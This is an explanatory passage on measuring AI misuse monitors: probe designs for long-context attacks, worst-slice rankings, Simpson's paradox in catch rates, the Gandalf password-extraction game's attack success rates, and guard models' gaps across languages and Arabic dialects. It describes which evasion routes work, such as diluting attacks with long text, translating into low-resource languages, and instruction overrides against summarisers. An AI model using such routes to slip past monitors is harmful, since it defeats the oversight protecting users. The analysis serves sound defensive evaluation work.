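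A plain attention probe can also catch long attacks if its training data includes long inputs. One trained this way missed only 1.34% of them. But the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training chips' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The AlphaEvolve probe avoided that expense and scored 2.53%, against 2.38% for the probe trained on long inputs.

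How a probe combines tokens also affects how well it handles other kinds of variation, such as typos. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested several of the same designs on Llama-3.1-8B, with thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms. A typo in every second word lowered the catch rate of attention and MultiMax probes by about 4 percentage points, compared with 17 for a probe that averages evenly over all tokens.

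However, a better design doesn't guarantee good performance on unfamiliar inputs. When David and colleagues left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 across five designs, even without typos. The simplest of these designs had an AUROC of 0.998 on familiar data.

### Ranking by the worst slice

A reader worried that attackers will pick the attack slice a classifier misses most often might rank the classifiers by their highest miss rate on any attack slice instead of by the score. Here are both rankings for ten of the sixteen classifiers.

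| Classifier | Score | Rank by score | Worst miss rate | Rank by worst miss rate | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1 | 20.65% | 3 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 2 | 33.87% | 7 | 0.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 2.38% | 3 | 35.50% | 8 | 1.17% |
| Ten-token windows, tested with MultiMax | 2.50% | 4 | 22.97% | 5 | 1.85% |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.53% | 5 | 32.05% | 6 | 1.72% |
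| Ten-token windows (selected) | 2.64% | 6 | 42.46% | 11 | 1.23% |
| Plain attention | 3.53% | 9 | 87.88% | 15 | 0.0% |
| Linear, even average | 6.18% | 13 | 99.13% | 16 | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 8.63% | 14 | 14.15% | 2 | 13.55% |
| Attention, tested with MultiMax | 21.93% | 15 | 8.35% | 1 | 43.97% |

The two classifiers with the lowest worst miss rates rank fourteenth and fifteenth by score. The attention probe tested with MultiMax never missed more than 8.35% of any kind of attack, but it flagged 44% of harmless long inputs and 70% of harmless security conversations. The linear probe with a moving average, a design from researchers at Anthropic, flagged 14% of the harmless long inputs and 75% of the security conversations. Few services could use either one as it stands, so a classifier's worst miss rate, like any catch rate, means little without its false alarm rates.

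One solution is to set a limit on false alarms, then compare the worst miss rates of the classifiers that meet it. If a classifier may flag at most 2% of each slice of ordinary traffic, eleven of the sixteen qualify. Of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest worst miss rate, followed by the ten-token windows tested with MultiMax. The best five are also the best five by score, in a different order. This ranking exposes the weakness of the plain attention probe, which comes tenth of the eleven.

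Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on false alarms, but dropped them because they created confusing jumps. For example, a 2% limit would accept a classifier that flags 1.9% of ordinary prompts but reject one that flags 2.1%, even though the difference may be chance. Alternatively, the score could use the worst miss rate instead of the average, M. With that change, Gemini 2.5 Flash still ranks first, and the plain attention probe falls from ninth to twelfth.

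These rankings also depend on thresholds that the researchers tuned on short prompts. An operator could instead use a batch of harmless long inputs to set a separate threshold for long inputs. That would probably help the probes that catch nearly all long attacks but also flag too many harmless inputs, since they could flag fewer inputs and still catch most attacks.

### No winner on every slice

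The best results on the nine slices come from at least six different classifiers. The attention probe tested with MultiMax had the fewest misses on multi-turn attacks, published jailbreaks and reworded attacks, and tied for the fewest on long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the best overall score but did not have the best result on any slice.

Improving the probes for long inputs did not fix their other weaknesses. The selected probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of reworded ones. An early AlphaEvolve design missed 7.79% of long attacks but 42.28% of published jailbreaks. The plain attention probe missed only 2.40% of those jailbreaks. Replacing one of these two probes with the other would mainly change which kind of attack an attacker would use. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

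Small differences in score aren't a good reason to prefer one design over another. A probe's results depend partly on the random numbers used to start its training, so the researchers trained each probe 100 times and kept the version that did best on the validation data. When they simulated repeating this procedure, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's 51% of the time and the plain attention probe more than 99% of the time. They preferred it to the variant tested with MultiMax, which scored slightly better, because that variant's results were much less consistent.

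### Sending the doubtful cases to a language model

A probe and a language model can also be combined in a cascade. The probe passes inputs that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one and sends the rest to the language model for a decision. The best combination of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 8% of inputs to Flash and scored better than either did alone. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every input scored better than Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap.

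A cascade can correct the probe's mistakes only when the probe's score falls between the two thresholds, because it sends only those cases to the language model. If harmless text dilutes a long attack so much that its score falls below the lower threshold, the cascade misses it. The study gives only a combined score for each cascade, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the slices where the probe was weakest.

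The language model may also miss more attacks when inputs are long. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks but 55.41% of long ones, though the larger Flash showed no such gap. *Classifier Context Rot* found that newer models, including Gemini 3.1, missed dangerous actions by AI agents 2 to 30 times as often when those actions followed a very long stretch of harmless activity.

### Later Gemini safeguards

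Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the misuse probes Google now runs in Gemini products, but give no error rates for those probes. Google has since added other protections. AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that on 30 September 2026 the company withheld its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that vetted cyber defenders got the model first, without guardrails, through what Google calls the Fairwind Program.

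Such a program could ease the tradeoff between misses and false alarms. If many security professionals have separate access, a false alarm on a harmless security question does less damage on the public service, so Google can use a lower threshold there. The program helps much less with false alarms on ordinary coding requests, which have most of the weight in the score.

Argon became generally available to developers on 13 October. Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini Analysis (Defender's View)* (2026), a blog post from an AI security company, reports that the model comes with real-time screening for cyber and biological misuse that takes the context of the conversation into account. That context could help the screening catch multi-turn attacks, since the selected probe missed a quarter of them.

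Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates the safeguards' coverage separately from their robustness to deliberate attack. Both evaluations separate cybersecurity from chemical and biological harm, so readers can see a weakness to jailbreaks in one field that an average over both might hide.

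## Simpson's paradox and the Gandalf attack game

Kramár and colleagues compared sixteen classifiers on the same attacks. Comparisons between products often use different attacks for each product, because each developer collects its own. If one developer's test set contains mostly easy attacks and another's mostly hard ones, the second developer's monitor can have the lower overall catch rate even if it is better on every kind of attack.

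Here is an invented example with two monitors that have the same false alarm rate.

| Monitor | Plain attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught | All attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 855 of 900 (95%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 895 of 1,000 (89.5%) |
| B | 291 of 300 (97%) | 350 of 700 (50%) | 641 of 1,000 (64.1%) |

B catches a larger share of each kind of attack, but its overall catch rate is 25 percentage points lower. This is because B was tested on seven times as many disguised attacks, which are much harder for both monitors to catch.

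Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a real example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Overall, the share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China, but within every age group it was higher in China. Italy's patients were older on average, and older patients were more likely to die.

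### Recomputing on a common mix

The remedy is standardisation, which averages each monitor's catch rates across slices, using the same mix of attacks as weights for every monitor. The aggregate catch rate is also a weighted average, but its weights can differ between monitors.

On an equal mix of plain and disguised attacks, A catches 67.5% and B catches 73.5%. On A's original mix, the figures are 89.5% and 92.3%, and on B's they are 56.5% and 64.1%. B leads whenever both monitors are compared on the same mix because it is better on both types of attack, so the choice of mix affects only the size of its lead. If each monitor were better on one type, the choice of mix could determine which one leads.

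The averages that Tehabsim and colleagues reported were already standardised in this sense, because they gave every attack family equal weight.

Unequal mixes can reverse a ranking only if the slices differ in difficulty by more than the monitors differ in quality. A monitor's aggregate catch rate always lies between its lowest and highest slice results, so if B's worst slice result were better than A's best, no pair of mixes could put A ahead.

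Standardisation can make a comparison less precise. The equal mix gives half the weight to A's result on only 100 disguised attacks, and the 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 31% to 50%. B's six-point lead on the equal mix therefore has a margin of error of about five points. The method also requires the catch rate for each type of attack, so readers can't use it when a developer publishes only an aggregate rate.

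### Where unequal mixes come from

Red-teamers and automated attackers change tactics when a defence stops them, so a better defence may face harder attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), for example, an automated attacker searched separately for ways past each defence, so the success rates come from different sets of attacks.

People who choose their own tactics also tend to favor a few. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge in which 51% of the dialogues used impersonation or fictional scenarios. But success rates across the seven main attack families ranged only from 9.4% to 17.2%, so changing the mix of these families could not have moved their overall success rate by more than eight percentage points. An uneven mix matters more when the families differ as much as plain and disguised attacks do in the invented example.

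Traffic can also change after a monitor's release. If a company compared its old monitor's catch rate over its final year with its new monitor's catch rate in its first month, it could mistake a shift in the mix of attacks for a difference between the monitors.

Sometimes a monitor returns no verdict, perhaps because an input is too long or a check times out. Suppose B gave no verdict on half of its disguised attacks, and the tester left those attacks out of the count. If B still caught half of the rest, its aggregate catch rate would rise from 64.1% to 71.7%. But if the service let the unchecked attacks through, B would have stopped only 46.6% of all attacks.

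### The Gandalf game

Gandalf is a public online game from the security company Lakera. Players try to make a language model reveal a secret password, and each new level adds or changes the defences. Since May 2023, more than a million players have submitted over 40 million prompts and password guesses. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised version that ran for about five weeks in late 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players.

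The game has six levels. Players must enter the correct password to advance, so the researchers don't need a judge to decide whether an attack worked. The last two columns show how often players failed when the model acted as a general chatbot.

| Level | Defence | Failed, GPT-3.5 | Failed, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 10% | 11% |
| B | Short instruction to keep the password secret | 21% | 20% |
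| C1 | B plus a filter for certain words | 52% | 43% |
| C2 | B plus a second model call that checks the exchange | 15% | 39% |
| C3 | Longer, more detailed instruction | 82% | 93% |
| D | C1's filter, C2's checker and C3's instruction | 81% | 78% |

The game randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models (the two above and GPT-4o-mini). It also assigned one of three setups: a general chatbot, a tool that summarises text, or a chatbot restricted to one topic. Everyone started with levels A and B, then played the three C levels in random order. Only players who had beaten all three C levels could try D.

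Even this trial ended up with unequal mixes of models across setups. On 23 October, the researchers changed the assignment odds to fill gaps in the data. GPT-3.5's share of new players fell from 60% to 25%, while the summarising setup's share rose from a third to about 45%. A simple comparison of setups would therefore partly reflect differences between models. Pfister and colleagues avoid this by comparing the setups separately for each model. With all three models, players solved the fewest levels on average in the summarising setup.

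### Which attacks work best

The researchers also wanted to know which kinds of attack were most successful. They took the last prompt from each player's attempt at a level and used a classifier to sort these prompts into nine categories, including direct requests, requests for partial information and attempts to override the model's instructions.

Comparing attack categories by the share of prompts that succeeded would be misleading, because the level affects both which attacks players choose and how likely those attacks are to succeed. Before each level, players read a description that hints at the defence. Direct requests usually work at level A, which has no defence, so they would look effective if players made most of them there. An attack that players used only at C3 would look weak. The choice of model could distort the comparison in the same way.

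Write d for a combination of level and model, a for an attack category and s for a setup. The raw success rate is

Σ_d P(success | a, d, s) × P(d | a, s)

The last term is the share of category a's uses that faced combination d, so each category has its own weights. Pfister and colleagues replace these with weights that are the same for every category:

Σ_d P(success | a, d, s) × P(d | s)

This is standardisation, used here to compare attacks, with the defences as the slices. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time at an easy level and 10% at a hard one. If players make 80% of their attempts with it at the easy level, its raw success rate is 74%. If the two levels are equally common in the whole dataset, its adjusted rate is 50%.

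Pfister and colleagues call the result an interventional success rate. It estimates how often attacks would succeed if an experimenter made attackers use category a, whatever defence they faced. In the notation of causal inference, it is E[Y | setup = s, do(attack category = a)], where Y is 1 if an attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the category.

After this adjustment, attempts to override instructions succeeded about 20% of the time against the general chatbot and 50% in the summarising setup, a difference that an average over the setups would have hidden. A summariser is supposed to summarise a user's text, so an attacker first has to get the model to treat that text as an instruction. A general chatbot already follows the user's instructions, and the most successful attacks against it included indirect requests, requests for partial information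 and requests for fiction.

The adjusted rates depend on the assumption that nothing else affects both the choice of attack and its success. Player skill could affect both, since better players may prefer certain attacks and also carry them out better. The rates also exclude every prompt before the last. A player who fails with twenty direct requests and then wins with a story adds one success for fiction and no failures for direct requests. At level C3 with GPT-3.5, successful players of the general setup needed 28 prompts on average, so an adjusted rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all such prompts work. The researchers left out level D because too few players reached it.

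False alarm rates also depend on the mix of prompts tested. Pfister and colleagues tested the general chatbot's defences on 1,000 ordinary prompts and on 60 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, level C1 blocked 2.4% of the ordinary prompts and 23.7% of the look-alikes. With GPT-3.5, it blocked 8.7% and 28.0%. GPT-4o-mini had the lower rate on both sets, but it would appear worse if one vendor tested it on the look-alikes and another tested GPT-3.5 on the ordinary prompts.

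### A harm that the pooled results hid

A pooled result can also hide harm when the mix is the same before and after a change. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three open models to avoid gender bias, then looked for bias spillover, where reducing one bias worsens another. They used multiple-choice questions about people who differ in a trait such as age, religion or physical appearance. Half the questions are ambiguous and don't give enough information to pick a person, so the correct answer is "unknown" or similar. The other half give enough information.

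The pooled results suggest no spillover, since accuracy rose for every trait in all three models, but the results for physical appearance look very different when the two halves are separated. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
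| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |

All three falls were statistically significant. Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 for disability. This harm shows up only when the results are split by both trait and context. Splitting by context alone would have missed it, because average accuracy over all traits rose by about three to four points even on the ambiguous questions.

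Paraschou and colleagues connect their result to Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of a full reversal requires every subgroup to show either the opposite of the pooled effect or no effect. Here only the ambiguous half showed the opposite effect. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) uses a broader definition that allows two causes, unequal mixes of subgroups and effects that differ between subgroups. The bias result comes from the second.

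Standardising to an equal mix would not reveal this harm, because the two halves are already almost equal in size and the gain on clear questions outweighs the loss on ambiguous ones. But the pooled result for appearance would turn negative if ambiguous questions made up more than about 59% of the mix for Llama, 70% for Mistral or 78% for Qwen.

The size of the harm also depends on how missing answers are counted. Before training, Mistral gave no valid answer to 31 of the 788 ambiguous questions about appearance, and the accuracy figures exclude these. After training, it gave no valid answer to only one. If missing answers counted as wrong, Mistral's accuracy would have fallen by 7.6 points rather than 11.0.

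The training may just have made the models more likely to name a person, which raises accuracy when the text supports an answer and lowers it otherwise. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the new wrong answers follow stereotypes. The models clearly made more unfounded guesses about appearance, but those guesses weren't necessarily more prejudiced.

### When to trust the pooled figure

*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) explains that the same data can require opposite conclusions depending on what causes what, so the numbers alone can't show whether the pooled or the split result is right. Suppose a drug trial gives one answer overall and the opposite answer within each subgroup. If the subgroups are men and women, and sex affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, the split result is right. If the subgroups are patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment,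 the pooled result may be right, because lowering blood pressure may be how the drug works. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would then remove part of the drug's effect.

For monitors, the equivalent question is whether the monitor changed the mix of attacks. If two vendors collected the attacks for A and B before testing, the monitors didn't affect the mixes, so the standardised comparison is the right one and B is better.

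But suppose a company randomly assigns similar attackers to A or B, and those who face B start disguising their attacks because B notifies them when it blocks something. B's harder mix is now a result of using B. Out of every 1,000 attacks, 359 get past B and only 105 get past A, so A protects the service better, even though B is better at recognising both kinds of attack. Pearl proves that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must also make it more likely overall, provided that the action doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes. That condition isn't met here, because using B changes the mix of attacks.

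A's advantage would last only as long as its attackers kept sending plain attacks. If they learned to disguise all of them, 60% would get past A, compared with 50% for B. The pooled figures are right for the behaviour seen in the test, but predicting what would happen if that behaviour changed requires the split figures.

The same reasoning applies to Gandalf. The researchers had to adjust for the level when comparing attacks, because the level influences which attack players choose. But they shouldn't adjust for the kind of attack when comparing defences against people who adapt, because the defence also influences that choice. Holding the mix of attacks fixed across defences would remove the players' adaptation from the result.

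Splitting the data into groups can also mislead when the monitor influences which attackers end up in each group. Fairness researchers have warned about a related problem with breakdowns. With GPT-3.5, players failed less often at C2 than at B, although C2 has all of B's defences and an extra check. This is probably because only players who had already beaten B could try C2. With GPT-4, players failed less often at D than at C3, and everyone who reached D had already beaten C3.

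A comparison of setups at level D has the same problem. In the general setup, 24.4% of players beat all the C levels, and 2.9% of those beat D. In the summarising setup, only 6.3% of players beat all the C levels, but 6.3% of those beat D. The summarising setup is the hardest, yet it looks easier than the general one at level D, probably because its early levels had removed more of the weaker players. The numbers are small, however, and probably no more than a few dozen players beat D in the summarising setup.

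A monitor could look worse in the same way if a tester split its results by conversation length. If it stops most unskilled attackers at their first message, mainly skilled ones will remain in the long conversations. Its catch rate there could be lower than that of a weaker monitor that let more unskilled attackers continue. Splitting by a trait fixed before the monitor acts, such as the language of the first message, is safer. But Pearl shows that this can still create a false association if the trait shares hidden causes with both the choice of monitor and the outcome.

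### How often full reversals happen

Documented full reversals are very rare in safety evaluations. The bias study found harm in only one of its two halves, and Pfister and colleagues don't report that their adjustment reversed any ranking. In simulations that the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, less than about 3% of randomly generated tables showed a full reversal. But real evaluations aren't random, and red-teamers who move to harder attacks when a defence improves create the conditions for a reversal.

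Published reversals may also be rare because researchers usually test every monitor on the same attacks, which rules out a reversal caused by different mixes of attacks. Vendors who use their own test sets often publish only an aggregate catch rate, so readers couldn't detect any reversal.

A difference in attack mix too small to reverse a ranking can still hide most of the gap between two monitors. If 60% of A's attacks and 50% of B's were plain, A would catch 73.0% and B 73.5%. The two would look about equally good, although B would lead by about five or six points if both faced the same mix, whether 60% or 50% plain.

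## Guard models across languages and dialects

One of the easiest ways to change an attack is to translate it. A free translation tool can turn an English request into Zulu and turn the answer back into English. The request keeps its meaning, so a successful attack is almost as useful to the attacker as one in English, unless the model is poor at the other language.

Guard models are language models trained to label a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe, usually with mostly English examples. A guard trained on English can often recognise a harmful request in French, because the underlying language model was trained on a lot of French text and represents equivalent sentences in the two languages in similar ways. This works less well for languages that are rare in the model's training data. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Alibaba's report on its own guard, mentions weaker results in early tests on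 the language families that include Russian, Finnish, Arabic and Indonesian.

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models often answered harmful requests in other languages that they refused in English, especially in languages with little training data. Developers have since begun training guards on translated examples. PolyGuard, for instance, covers 17 languages. The best guards now do almost as well in other major languages as in English, but some well-known ones still do much worse.

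### Misinformation in eight languages

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, collected false claims from fact-checkers in eight regions and turned them into 440 requests for articles that present the claims as true. They translated every request by hand into eight languages, then swapped in the names of other countries and people to get about 84,000 prompts per language. Three generations of Meta's Llama Guard flagged the following shares as unsafe.

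| Language | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 0.7% | 10.2% | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 5.5% | 5.0% | 46.7% |
| English | 4.2% | 6.1% | 42.6% |
| Nepali | 0.2% | 4.0% | 42.2% |
| French | 1.5% | 8.3% | 37.8% |
| Turkish | 0.2% | 7.6% | 33.8% |
| Farsi | 0.2% | 4.7% | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 1.4% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged an average of 37% of the prompts across the eight languages, but only 9% in Igbo, a language of Nigeria. The prompts are the same in every language, so a different mix of requests can't explain the gap. Chance can't explain it either, because even if the 84,000 variations count as only 440 independent prompts, the margin of error is about five percentage points for English and three for Igbo.

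Another cause of the low rates in English is that many of the false claims fall outside the harms Llama Guard's developers trained it to flag. One prompt asks for an article saying that full-time jobs fell throughout the Biden administration, which is misleading but defames nobody. Llama Guard 3 flagged far more than its predecessors mainly because Meta had added a defamation category.

Khan and colleagues didn't run the guards on harmless prompts, so the false alarm rates are unknown. Llama Guard 3 may do better in Urdu than in English, or it may flag more of everything in Urdu. Its scores may also be lower for all Igbo text, in which case a separate threshold for Igbo would recover some of the missed prompts. The researchers tested a fact-checking system on 400 requests based on true claims, in all eight languages. Running the guards on those requests would help settle both questions.

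The language in which a guard catches the least isn't always the best one for an attacker, because the target model's compliance also varies by language. GPT-4o wrote the false articles less often in Igbo than in most other languages. Llama-3.3-70B complied with more than 97% of the Nepali requests about each region, so an attacker using that model might do better in Nepali, even though Llama Guard 3 flags 42% of the Nepali prompts.

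### Six major languages

*The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) compares six newer guards on 72,229 test items in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. Two of the guards are from Manohararajah and Thangarasa's own company, Exstill, which designs chips. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a guard misses harmful items or flags harmless ones. The last two columns show false alarms on two sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

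| Guard | F1, English prompts | F1, prompts in the other five languages | Harmless prompts flagged, PHTest | Harmless prompts flagged, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.9 | 88.3 | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| Exstill 4B | 88.9 | 87.7 | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 88.1 | 85.5 | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| Exstill 1.7B | 88.0 | 86.5 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 86.3 | 83.4 | 17.8% | 90.5% |
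| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8 | 56.3 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Five of the guards lose less than three points outside English, but Llama Guard 4 loses nearly 20. The two 4B guards at the top are about equally good at finding harm, yet one flags 82% of the OR-Bench prompts and the other 7%. Manohararajah and Thangarasa don't split the false alarms by language, so a guard with a similar F1 in German and English could still flag more harmless prompts in German.

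The F1 scores are also somewhat inflated. Qwen3Guard and the Exstill guards can label a prompt "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. For each benchmark, the researchers counted that label as safe or unsafe, whichever gave the better score, but an operator has to choose before seeing the prompts. According to *YuFeng-XGuard*, counting "controversial" as unsafe raises the F1 of Qwen3Guard 4B from 46.2 to 81.9 on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, but lowers it from 81.9 to 63.4 on the English ToxicChat.

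The drop for Llama Guard 4 probably exaggerates the effect of language, because the English and non-English prompts come from different benchmarks. Alibaba's results allow a fairer comparison because they cover both an English benchmark, WildGuardTest, and a translation of it into 17 languages. Llama Guard 4 scored 71.5 on the original and 62.4 on the translation. Qwen3Guard 4B, with "controversial" counted as unsafe, scored 87.8 and 86.3. So Llama Guard 4 is weaker outside English, though perhaps by nine points rather than 20.

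### Six varieties of Arabic

Dialect differences within a language can matter too. Arabic speakers mostly write formal text in Modern Standard Arabic but talk in regional dialects, and many also write to chatbots in dialect. Abdelnasser and colleagues gathered 8,270 harmful prompts, nearly all from existing datasets, and put them into Modern Standard Arabic. They then used a language model to translate the prompts into Egyptian, Syrian, Lebanese, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic, sent all six versions to three Arabic language models, and had guard models judge the replies.

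To check the guards, people labelled 1,440 of the replies, 20 for each combination of 12 harm categories and six varieties. Qwen3Guard agreed with the human labels on 84.7% of these replies, Llama Guard 4 on 65.3% and PolyGuard on 59.0%. These rates make the guards look better than they are, because only 610 of the replies were unsafe and a guard that never flagged anything would have scored 57.6%. PolyGuard caught 6.7% of the unsafe replies.

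The table shows catch rates by category, with 95% confidence intervals for Qwen3Guard. Its false alarm rates are calculated from the published catch rates and accuracies.

| Category | Unsafe replies | Qwen3Guard caught | Qwen3Guard false alarms | Llama Guard 4 caught | PolyGuard caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | 43 | 81.4% (67–90) | 1% | 16.3% | 2.3% |
| Intellectual property | 69 | 82.6% (72–90) | 6% | 42.0% | 1.4% |
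| Violent crimes | 60 | 83.3% (72–91) | 17% | 20.0% | 8.3% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 63 | 87.3% (77–93) | 9% | 33.3% | 9.5% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 33 | 87.9% (73–95) | 36% | 39.4% | 9.1% |
| Sexual content | 45 | 88.9% (77–95) | 27% | 31.1% | 8.9% |
| Hate | 42 | 90.5% (78–96) | 28% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| Nonviolent crimes | 58 | 91.4% (81–96) | 11% | 19.0% | 3.4% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 60 | 91.7% (82–96) | 8% | 23.3% | 5.0% |
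| Privacy | 49 | 91.8% (81–97) | 21% | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| Other harms | 55 | 96.4% (88–99) | 11% | 18.2% | 7.3% |
| Sex-related crimes | 33 | 100% (90–100) | 31% | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| All | 610 | 89.0% (87–91) | 18% | 23.4% | 6.7% |

Qwen3Guard's catch rates range from 81% to 100% across categories, but the differences may be due to chance. If its true rate were 89% in every category, a spread at least this wide would occur about one time in seven. Its false alarm rates differ much more. It flagged only one safe reply about defamation, where its catch rate was lowest, and nearly a third of the safe replies about sex-related crimes, where it caught everything. Some of the variation in catch rates probably comes from how readily it flags each subject. For Llama Guard 4, the differences in catch rates between categories are too large to be chance.

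To get enough unsafe examples, the researchers filled about half of each cell with replies that at least one guard had flagged, which raises the catch rates. Qwen3Guard flagged 48% of the labelled replies but only about 11% of all replies in the study. Among the labelled replies it didn't flag, 9% were unsafe. If flagged and unflagged replies were unsafe at the same rates across the whole study as in the labelled sample, Qwen3Guard's catch rate would be roughly 50% to 60% rather than 89%, and its false alarm rate about 3% rather than 18%.

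Abdelnasser and colleagues don't give catch rates for each variety of Arabic, and their test could reveal little about dialects because the models nearly always answered in Modern Standard Arabic, whatever variety the prompt was in. Only 22 of the 1,440 replies were in a dialect. This helps monitors that read replies, but not those that read prompts, since an attacker who switches dialect changes the prompt but usually not the language of the answer.

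Some models gave harmful answers more often when the prompt was in dialect. Qwen3Guard flagged 21.5% of Karnak 1's replies to prompts in the standard form and 24% to 27% of its replies to dialect prompts, averaged over 11 categories. For ALLaM 2, the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. The largest effect was in Qwen 3.8 27B, a multilingual model that the researchers tested separately. The share of its replies to intellectual property prompts that were flagged rose from 3.0% in the standard form to between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects.

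### What 20 attacks can show

A breakdown into 72 cells looks thorough, but 20 attacks are too few to measure a catch rate well. If a guard catches 17 of 20, the observed rate is 85%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%. This is a Wilson interval, the kind in the table above. For an observed rate p from n attacks, with z = 1.96, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

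Halving the width takes about four times as many attacks. With 68 of 80 caught, the interval runs from 76% to 91%.

Only unsafe replies count towards a catch rate, and a SalamahBench cell has just eight or nine of them on average. If a guard catches seven of eight, the confidence interval runs from 53% to 98%. A guard with a true catch rate of 60% still has about an 11% chance of catching at least seven of eight, so its weakness in a cell can go unnoticed.

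A tester can calculate how often bad luck alone will produce a low worst-slice catch rate. Suppose a guard truly catches 90% of attacks in every one of 72 cells, with 20 attacks in each. Any given cell has only about a 1.1% chance of showing a catch rate of 70% or less. But the chance that at least one cell does so is

1 − (1 − 0.011)^72 ≈ 56%

So even a guard with no weak cell would have a published minimum of 70% or lower more often than not. This bias grows with the number of cells and shrinks with the number of attacks in each. A company that tests more languages will therefore tend to report a lower minimum than one that tests fewer, even if their guards are equally good.

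Most breakdowns have too few attacks to show that a catch rate is high. To show with 95% confidence that a guard catches more than 95% of a slice, a tester needs 59 attacks without a miss, or 93 with one miss. The same calculation gave Gao's minimum batch of 59 harmless prompts. A guard that catches 98% of attacks has about a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row.

### Retesting, correcting and pooling

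The simplest remedy is to collect more attacks where the first results look bad. A tester might begin with 20 attacks per cell, then gather 100 new ones for each of the few lowest-scoring cells. The second estimate should use only the new attacks, because bad luck probably helped put those cells among the lowest, and including the first 20 would keep the estimate too low. A cell that first showed 70% but has a true rate of 90% would probably show about 90% on the new attacks, with an interval from roughly 83% to 94%. Much of the material already exists in SalamahBench, where the three models gave 2,088 replies to defamation prompts, of which people labelled 120.

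A second remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. The crudest method is to divide the permitted 5% error rate by the number of cells. With 72 cells, the interval for 17 catches out of 20 widens to 47–97%. Showing that every cell has a catch rate above 95% would then require 142 attacks per cell with no misses, or more than 10,000 attacks in total.

Abdelnasser and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, to compare each dialect with the standard form across three models and 11 categories. That makes 165 tests, about eight of which would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k/165, where k is its place in the order. It treats that result and all those before it as significant. On average, no more than about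 5% of these significant results should be false.

For example, Fanar 2 gave a flagged reply to 34 intellectual property prompts only in Saudi Arabic and to 14 only in standard Arabic, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For Lebanese Arabic, the counts were 34 and 17, which would normally count as a significant difference but did not after the correction. Such corrections make sense before publishing a claim that a guard is weak in some dialect, but less so when deciding which cells to retest, since retesting a sound cell does much less harm than overlooking a weak one.

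A third remedy is a hierarchical model, which uses the other slices to improve the estimate for each one. It assumes that the true catch rates vary around a common mean and estimates how much they vary. In a simple version, the estimate for a slice with n attacks is

(number caught + k × mean) / (n + k)

This is like adding k imaginary attacks to each slice, which the guard catches at the mean rate. k is larger when the true rates seem to vary less. The estimated rate moves a long way towards the mean for small slices but barely moves for large ones.

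For Qwen3Guard's 12 categories, k is about 110. The adjustment raises the model's estimated catch rate for defamation from 81% to about 87% and lowers its estimated rate for sex-related crimes from 100% to about 92%. Both adjusted estimates are probably more accurate than the raw figures, because much of the spread between categories could be chance.

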